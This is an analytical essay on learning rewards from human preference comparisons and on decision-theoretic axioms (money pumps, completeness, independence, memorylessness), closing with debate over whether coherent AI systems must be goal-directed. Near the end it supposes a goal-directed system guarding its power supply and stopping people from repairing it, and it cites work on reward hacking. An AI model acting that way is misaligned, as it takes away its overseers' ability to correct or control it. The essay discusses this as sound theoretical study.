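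The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers to learn from. With about 20 to 90 answers, the rewards learned from regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

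The experiment shows that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it does not show that they judge decisions instead of outcomes. The van always moved as directed, and when chance plays no part, regret differs from summed reward plus expected future reward only by the value of the starting state. In the table, the two measures agree about the walking clips and disagree only about the risky action. People could therefore have produced these findings by mentally finishing each clip and then ranking the complete trajectories by a plain sum of rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses regret to simulate human answers, notes that the models agree for full trajectories with the same start and end if no chance is involved.

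*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, though it comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Untrained subjects again leaned towards regret. But training people to calculate either regret or summed reward shifted their answers towards that quantity, and so did showing its value next to each clip. The wording of the question also had some effect. Subjects asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" gave answers closer to summed reward than those asked which path they preferred, although each group had only nine people.

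They also ran a version with chance, in which tunnels sent the van to random places. They asked one group which path reflected better decision-making and another which path they would prefer to start with. Neither question moved answers significantly towards the measure it was meant to encourage, and the second moved them towards regret instead. Each group had ten people, so the result doesn't settle whether viewers give credit for luck.

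Other evidence that people don't always choose by summed reward is harder to interpret. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics study in which five volunteers could see each clip's total reward. In some comparisons most still chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They may have been judging the quality of the decisions, or they may have cared about graceful movement, which the reward left out.

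### What viewers assume will happen next

Modelling preferences by regret, which compares an agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, assumes that viewers know what the best behaviour is and expect the agent to follow it from then on. A viewer who doubts the agent might prefer a slow, safe road to a fast one along a cliff, even if the fast road is optimal for a perfect driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each action against what the viewer believes the agent will do.

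The test used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three then compared pairs in which one drive was faster and the other more cautious. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

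A judge's mistaken beliefs about how an agent will act can lead to worse training. In a simulated grid with cliffs, where half of the agent's moves were random, the trained agent scored −8.45 on average when a simulated judge expected perfect execution and −7.36 when the judge expected the true level of randomness. But when only one move in ten was random, the agent scored 3.11 with the judge who expected perfection and 1.47 with the judge who expected the true level.

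*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) separates what a person wants from what they believe. In its model, a viewer scores a clip by its summed reward plus V(s), the viewer's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of future reward from the final state s. In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure, and a viewer prefers a clip in which it goes left because they wrongly think that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, next to the treasure. A program that assumes the viewer knows the map and chose the clip with less regret will infer that there is a large reward on the left. With a separate V, it can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation. Likewise, someone who likes to see a chess program capture the queen may want only to win and expect the capture to help.

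Their theorem rests on two axioms. The first is that a Markov reward represents a person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery they imagine following from it. (The imagined behaviour must be such that a clip has no permanent effect on how often the agent visits each state.) Under these axioms, some reward and V reproduce all the person's comparisons of clips, and any reward that does so also ranks the lotteries correctly. The theorem therefore assumes that people have an additive goal and shows how to recover it from comparisons of unfinished clips.

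On this account, a viewer who compares clips is comparing something close to Pitis's prospects. The viewer takes the history and the current state from the clip and assumes a policy for what comes next. Two people with the same goal can therefore disagree because they imagine different futures, which the researcher doesn't see.

Other researchers drop the plain sum. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lets the reward at each moment depend on a hidden summary of everything the viewer has seen so far. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses rewards that depend on the history and gives some moments more weight than others. Either could fit the repeat goal. But the first paper says the hidden summary might represent a real preference about the order of events, the viewer's changing mood, or a bias in how people add up their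 impressions. Only the preference is clearly part of the goal, and a better fit to the answers doesn't show which of the three the program has learned.

### Scores for whole texts

People or automatic graders usually judge a language model's complete answer. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications treat the answer as a single action. Its regret is then the best achievable score minus its own score. Two answers to the same prompt have the same best achievable score, which cancels out when they are compared, so regret and summed reward predict the same choices.

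The distinction between decisions and outcomes can still matter to the person judging. For example, a student can make a mistake in a math problem and get the right number anyway. An automatic check of the result gives the answer full marks, but a teacher who reads the reasoning may not.

Because the state is all the text so far, a score for the whole answer can always be split into rewards for single words, usually in many ways. Suppose a three-word answer scores 2. The rewards could be 0, 0 and 2. They could also be the change in expected score that each word causes. If the expected score is 0 before the first word, 0.5 after it and 1.5 after the second, those rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Both splits give the same total, so comparisons of complete answers give no reason to prefer either split.

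Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, derive the full set of rewards that lead to a given trained model, when training also penalises the model for moving away from its original version. The reward for a step is

α log( p_new / p_old ) + β(text before) − γ β(text after)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of that step under the trained and original models, α sets the strength of the penalty, and β can be any function of the text so far. When γ is 1 and β is 0 at the end, the β terms cancel within an answer, except for one that depends only on the prompt. The rewards for single words are therefore partly a matter of bookkeeping, and a high reward for a word need not mean that anyone likes that word.

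Kim and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it is likely to lead, so they train models on regret. At each of two model sizes, their method beat direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, on four of five mathematics benchmarks. With the larger model, however, a rival method based on the psychology of gains and losses beat theirs on all five. The training pairs consisted of correct and incorrect solutions, so these results are weak evidence of how people judge reasoning.

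Splitting a score into rewards also requires that a score exists, and when many people judge the answers, there may not be one. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the logistic formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible.

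*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how such cycles interact with compression. A reward model normally turns the prompt and the complete answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from it. If A and C have the same representation, they get the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them, although only a third of people prefer A to C. If the representation distinguishes all three, it loses no information, but there are still no scores that fit the preferences, because of the cycle.

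The paper proves that the model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts, one from merging different answers and one from inconsistency among the answers it keeps separate. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. The first part fell and the second rose as the representation grew in experiments with simulated data and with people's preferences about jokes and sushi, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

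Discarding information can't reduce the lowest achievable error, because a finer representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one made can still produce any scores the coarser one could. In the example with three answers, the lowest error is the same for both representations. If the measured total error rises with the finer representation, the cause must be how the model was fitted or some extra limit on its scores.

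These results concern summaries of complete answers. Memory is a separate problem that arises when the reward for each word depends on a summary of the text so far. If the summary leaves out the opening of a story, the reward for the last line can't depend on whether that line echoes the opening.

### Evidence on human discounting

Comparisons of single actions can't show how people discount, as Knox and colleagues note, because the discount factor has no effect on a sum with only one term. Evidence about discounting comes from choices between earlier and later rewards. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If value is proportional to money, the first choice requires a daily discount factor γ below 100/110, or about 0.91, and the second requires a γ above it. A different utility function for money would change the threshold, but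 both choices would still share it, so no fixed discount factor fits both.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce this pattern. If a reward after t days is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t, the first choice is between values of 100 and about 92, and the second is between 14.3 and 15.3. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, which concluded that the standard model of discounted sums "has little empirical support" as a description of human behaviour.

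Pitis replies that this doesn't invalidate discounting. People have limited time and ability to think, so they regularly violate the standards of rationality, and axioms about how a rational agent should choose don't predict that people will always choose that way. The same argument defends the variable discounts that Pitis favours, which depend on the state and action. If the person above waits 30 days and then takes the $100, they abandon their earlier plan only because the date has changed. Variable discounts don't account for that unless the state includes the date.

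The reply is a sound defence of a standard for rational choice, but it doesn't help a program that learns its reward from human answers. Such a program needs an accurate account of how people produce those answers, including their mistakes. If it uses a fixed discount factor but the person discounts hyperbolically, it may assign too much reward to whatever came first, when the person was only impatient. Even with an accurate model of the choices, the developers must decide whether the agent should take the $100 or wait for the $110, and that depends on which of the person's two choices they regard as the mistake.

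## Whether rationality requires these axioms

To say which of a person's choices was the mistake, we need a standard of rationality that doesn't just restate the disputed axiom. The usual standard is that a rational agent who knows every choice it will face never pays for something it could have kept for free. A money-pump argument describes a series of offers that would lead an agent to make such a payment if its preferences violated a certain axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, it gives only an argument that is almost a money pump, so it is harder to fault a traveller who violates continuity by accepting no added risk of death.

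### Cycles

Gustafsson opens with an example from 1955. Someone is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), and the alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). They prefer A to B and B to C because rank matters more to them than an extra $500, but they prefer C to A because an extra $1,000 matters more than rank. They pay the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. They end up with their original contract and $60 less.

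This catches only someone who doesn't look ahead. A professor who knew that all three offers were coming would take C and refuse the next trade, because it would lead on to the last one. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the same objection, that an agent can look at the full tree of choices before it acts. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a series of offers that works even so. In a version with the three contracts, the dean stops as soon as the professor accepts an offer:

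| Offer | If the professor accepts | If the professor refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Pays $20 and keeps A | Second offer |
| Second | Takes B | Third offer |
| Third | Takes C | Keeps A |

At the third offer the professor would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A with $20 less. They prefer A to B by more than $20, so they pay, although refusing all three offers would have left them with A for nothing. Because every acceptance ends the process, the argument doesn't require the professor to trust their judgement after they have made a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version that costs the professor over $1,000,000.

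The professor could escape by changing their preferences. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the point, because the argument was meant only to show that the original preferences are irrational.

Transitivity also excludes some patterns that involve indifference. Someone may be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in their coffee, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, yet still prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle by attaching small costs. Suppose that when the person is indifferent between two cups, making one a cent cheaper leads them to prefer it, and that they would pay more than two cents to have three lumps instead of one. They then prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. If they found neighbouring cups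 incomparable rather than equally good, a one-cent difference might not create a preference, so Gustafsson has to defend completeness before transitivity.

### Incomparable options

An agent can have complete preferences without having considered every pair of options. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Completeness fails only if comparing two options would produce no ranking.

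Suppose someone has a teaching job at $50,000 and can't compare it with an engineering job at $60,000. Cutting either salary by $1,000 makes that job worse but doesn't settle the comparison. They might exchange the teaching job for the engineering job, and then exchange that for the teaching job at $49,000. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but together they cost $1,000 a year.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that the person doesn't have to make the second exchange. They can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one they have turned down. If they look ahead and chance plays no part, this policy never makes them act against a preference. Suppose it ruled out one remaining option for being worse than the job they gave up, and left only an option that was even worse. By transitivity, all their remaining options would have been worse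 than that job, so they wouldn't have given it up.

Gustafsson has a stronger argument, which adds a principle of precaution. An agent shouldn't go on if going on could lead to something worse than what it can have now and couldn't lead to anything better. The person starts with the teaching job at $50,000 and gets up to four offers:

| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
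| First | Teaching at $49,000 | Second offer |
| Second | Teaching at $48,000 | Third offer |
| Third | Engineering at $60,000 | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Engineering at $59,000 | Teaching at $50,000 |

At the fourth offer they might choose either job. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to engineering at $59,000, which is worse than engineering at $60,000, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to engineering at $60,000. By the principle of precaution, they would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between teaching at $48,000 and engineering at $60,000, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could lead to teaching at $48,000, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to teaching at $49,000. So they accept a pay cut at the first offer, although they could have kept their job at full salary by refusing every offer.

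Someone who follows Thornley's policy can safely refuse the first offer, so they have no need for precaution. After refusing it, they won't take teaching at $48,000, and if they also turn down engineering at $60,000, they won't take it at $59,000. Either way, they end up with one of the two jobs at full salary. Gustafsson replies that taking the $59,000 job at the fourth offer wouldn't be irrational, because the $60,000 job is no longer available by then. This reply relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

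Even if Gustafsson is right about that, Thornley's reply still holds. It may be permissible to take the $59,000 job, but an agent that never does so loses nothing. Thornley is also asking a different question, which is whether advanced AI systems will in fact have complete preferences. An advanced AI system could reliably follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it.

Another answer to Thornley is that as the agent turns down more options, it comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. After turning down both jobs at their original salaries, it would accept neither at a lower salary, which looks like indifference. But an indifferent agent would always choose whichever job came with a $1,000 raise, while this agent might still choose the job without the raise.

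The policy has a more serious limitation when chance is involved. Someone who gives up the teaching job for a gamble and loses may have only worse jobs left, and the policy as stated forbids all of them. The natural repair is for the agent to carry out whatever plan was acceptable when it took the gamble. Its choices then depend on its past plans as well as its preferences.

Thornley argues more broadly against the claim, common in writing on AI risk, that theorems show that any agent is liable to avoidable losses unless it maximises expected utility. The VNM theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but as Thornley points out, they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. Money-pump arguments constrain preferences, but they need further assumptions, such as decision-tree separability, which someone can reasonably deny.

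Thornley adds that if completeness fails, money pumps haven't established the other axioms either, since Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. This is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson's argument against cycles and the argument for a weak form of independence don't assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has to avoid cycles and violations of that weak form of independence.

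Adding a small raise to one job distinguishes incomparable options from equally good ones, but it doesn't show that incomparability is a defect. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete. In the job example, someone with complete preferences who preferred neither job would be indifferent between them, so remaining undecided after one job's pay rose slightly would violate transitivity.

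### Past risks and plans

The main argument for independence compares choosing before a chance event with choosing after it. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond assumes that an agent partway through a decision tree behaves as it would if the tree began there, and that its behaviour depends only on the consequences available, not on the shape of the tree.

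The traveller faces a 30% chance that a strike will keep them at home. If they choose between Paris and Rome after learning that there is no strike, by the first assumption they take Paris. If they have to book in advance, the possible consequences and their probabilities are the same, so by the second assumption they still choose Paris, as independence requires. In a 2022 version of the theory, Hammond starts from avoiding regrettable consequences and again arrives at completeness, transitivity and independence.

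The best-known violation of independence is the Allais paradox, from 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of $1 million has been removed from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain $1 million must also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

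Suppose that someone with these preferences would also take a sure $1 million over a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They hold a free ticket with an 11% chance of reaching a second round, where they get a 10/11 chance of $5 million but may swap it for a sure $1 million. They know they would swap, so the ticket is effectively an 11% chance of $1 million. A seller now offers to remove the option to swap if they pay $100. They pay, because they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million, even with $100 less. Whatever happens, they end up $100 poorer than if they had kept the ticket and declined to swap.

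Edward McClennen replied that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it plans to keep the ticket rather than swap it and then carries out the plan. Gustafsson examines several versions of this idea. If the agent still prefers to swap when the second round comes, sticking to the plan means choosing against its preference. In another version, which Gustafsson attributes to McClennen, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. Gustafsson objects that the original preferences remain irrational, and that changing them is an extra option that could have drawbacks. Gustafsson also argues that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have lapsed.

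The dispute is about whether the reasons have lapsed. A resolute agent can say that not swapping is part of the best plan for the whole gamble, and that reaching the second round doesn't change this. Gustafsson judges each choice only by what the agent can still get. The money pump can't settle the dispute, because a resolute agent never pays the $100.

The economist Mark Machina defended a concern for past risks with another example, which Gustafsson retells. A mother has a treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either. If the coin lands heads, she wants Abigail to have the treat. But if she regarded the rest of the decision as a new one, as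 Hammond's first assumption requires, she would want to toss again after every toss.

Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Trajectories that record the toss already distinguish them. If trajectories have a utility of 1 when the winner of the toss gets the treat, 0 when the loser does, and ½ when there is no toss, then tossing and honouring the result has an expected utility of 1, and the mother satisfies all four VNM axioms. But if the state doesn't record how the coin landed, her preferences violate memorylessness, because she favours Abigail after heads and Benjamin after tails.

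Redescribing outcomes in the same way could also reconcile the Allais preferences with independence, since getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than simply getting nothing. If there were no limit on such redescriptions, no choice would ever violate independence. Gustafsson limits them by counting two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Under a limit of this kind, whether a choice violates the axiom depends on a judgement about what a rational agent may care about.

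### Promises, turns and the shape of a life

Money-pump arguments don't support memorylessness or additivity. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a trajectory utility, such as the repeat goal, in which the second choice should match the first. It starts with the plan that has the highest expected utility. At each later choice it compares complete trajectories by the same utilities, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. If it would rather keep its money, it never pays for something it could have had for free.

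Such an agent can still look exploitable. Someone who likes variety might pay $1 every evening to swap an Italian restaurant voucher for a Thai one, or the other way round. After ten evenings they have spent $10 and hold the kind of voucher they started with, but they have also had ten evenings of variety. If they prefer that to eating the same food every night and keeping the $10, they have lost nothing by their own standards.

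Decision-tree separability does not imply memorylessness. It requires the agent to disregard options that it can no longer reach, but the agent's actual past is part of every trajectory it can still complete. An agent with the repeat goal chooses between LL and LR after going left, and between RL and RR after going right. Separability allows it to go left in the first case and right in the second, but memorylessness requires it to make the same choice in both.

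Bowling and colleagues give an intuitive reason for each of the VNM axioms, remarking for instance that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. But they introduce their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because the reward hypothesis requires it for the reward to be Markov.

One could still defend memorylessness by arguing that the past is over, so an agent's reasons can come only from what it can still affect. That is a view about what matters, and it has implausible results in some ordinary cases. Suppose a woman promised her dying brother to scatter his ashes at sea, and nobody else knows about it. Apart from her own memory, the promise makes no difference to what will happen next. If the state leaves out the promise, memorylessness requires her to rank scattering the ashes at sea against scattering them in the garden as she would have if she had never promised. On some moral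 theories the promise would indeed no longer count, but she isn't being inconsistent if she thinks it does.

Gustafsson's objection to McClennen doesn't apply to promises. Someone who privately plans to visit the sea can drop the plan without wronging anybody. A promise, however, gives another person a claim, so one can accept that plans don't bind and still hold that promises do.

Taking turns is a similar case. Two children choose the film on alternate evenings. Over two evenings, a parent assigns a utility of 1 to each fair order, in which each child chooses once, and 0 to each order in which one child chooses twice. The utilities of the fair orders add up to 2 and those of the unfair ones to 0, so this goal fails the sum test for additivity. It also fails memorylessness, because whose turn it is depends on who chose last. A parent who cares about fairness would give the turn to the other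 child even if both children had forgotten who chose last and only the parent remembered. This is a problem for a defender who might say that only the children's feelings matter, and that the present state includes any resentment left over from yesterday.

A person may also care about the shape of their life, and think it better to go from a poor decade to a good one than the reverse. In the table, a good decade counts for 1 and a poor one for 0, with an adjustment for any rise or fall.

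| Life | Rises and falls matter equally | Falls matter more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good, then good | 2 | 2 |
| Good, then poor | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Poor, then good | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Poor, then poor | 0 | 0 |

The first set of preferences is additive. It counts a good first decade as 0.8 and a good second decade as 1.2, which a reward can do if the state includes the person's age. The second set fails the sum test, because the two sums are 2 and 1.7. This person minds the decline itself, and no weighting of separate decades can represent that. Their preferences needn't violate memorylessness, since a good second decade is better than a poor one whatever came before. Additivity still excludes these preferences, although the person maximises expected utility and no money pump can exploit them.

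It therefore seems more accurate to treat memorylessness and additivity as restrictions that a designer may choose for convenience. They greatly reduce the computation needed for learning and planning, and for a robot that collects cans they probably sacrifice nothing important. A requirement of rationality would have to give the agent itself a reason to change its preferences. The professor with cyclic preferences has such a reason, because they lead to paying for a contract the professor already had. The woman who made the promise has no such reason, and the extra computation that longer histories require doesn't give her one.

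### What a trajectory utility explains

The VNM axioms have better support, but applied to whole trajectories they exclude very little behaviour. For any deterministic policy, even one that depends on the history, we can assign a utility of 1 to every trajectory consistent with the policy and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy then gets 1 for certain, which is the maximum. For the policy "go right, then do the opposite", RL has a utility of 1, and LL, LR and RR have 0. If chance affects what happens, more trajectories are consistent with the policy, and each gets 1.

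This construction even covers the professor who trades in a circle. The trajectory with three trades and a $60 loss differs from the one in which the professor keeps the contract, so a utility function can rank it highest. Randomised policies are an exception, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options maximises expected utility only if the options have equal expected utility.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the idea that coherent AI systems must be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed,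 so a system that maximises a utility function isn't necessarily goal-directed.

A robot arm that twitches once a second because of a loose wire maximises a utility that is 1 if it twitches on schedule and 0 otherwise. But it won't guard its power supply or stop anyone from fixing the wire, though a system with the goal of twitching might.

Fernandez accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the VNM axioms and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Ruling out some behaviour requires restricting the possible utility functions.

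If utility depends only on the final state of the world, the professor's circle of trades cannot be justified, because it leads to the same contract with less money. But this restriction amounts to path-obliviousness, and it excludes caring about promises, taking turns or how anything came about, unless the final state records them. Anyone who argues that AI systems will have such utilities must also explain why the systems would care about nothing else.

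Another argument is that money and energy are useful for many goals, so an agent that wastes them is probably pursuing none of those goals well. This works for the professor, who has other uses for $60. It doesn't show that the robot arm is making a mistake, because the arm has no other use for its electricity.

A third restriction is to allow only simple utility functions. With twenty choices between two actions, a policy may have to specify an action after each of more than a million histories. The utility function that gives 1 to the policy's own trajectories is generally no shorter to describe than the policy, so it explains nothing. "Finish with exactly ten left moves" is far shorter, and it also predicts what the agent will do after a slip. But simplicity isn't enough, because a utility function explains behaviour only if it still fits when circumstances change. "Twitch as often as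 possible" is a simple goal that fits everything the arm has done so far, yet it wrongly predicts that the arm will protect its power supply.

Grace argues that coherence can push agents towards goal-directed behaviour even so. An agent that already cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently has a reason to remove the inconsistencies, and doing so would probably make it more effective. This depends on how the agent starts out, since the robot arm has no inconsistencies to remove. Training may produce a suitable agent, because a program that developers score on results loses points whenever it goes round in circles. But then the reason to expect goals is the training, and the VNM axioms add little to it.

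Requiring a Markov reward is also a restriction, but a weak one in a single environment. For any deterministic Markov policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, so the requirement mostly affects behaviour that depends on the past. The requirement is stronger if the same reward must also fit the agent's behaviour in other environments. For example, under the rewards of Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, the robot would stop recharging at low charge if its battery became reliable enough. A reward for following its old policy would fit its past behaviour equally well, but under that reward the robot would keep recharging.
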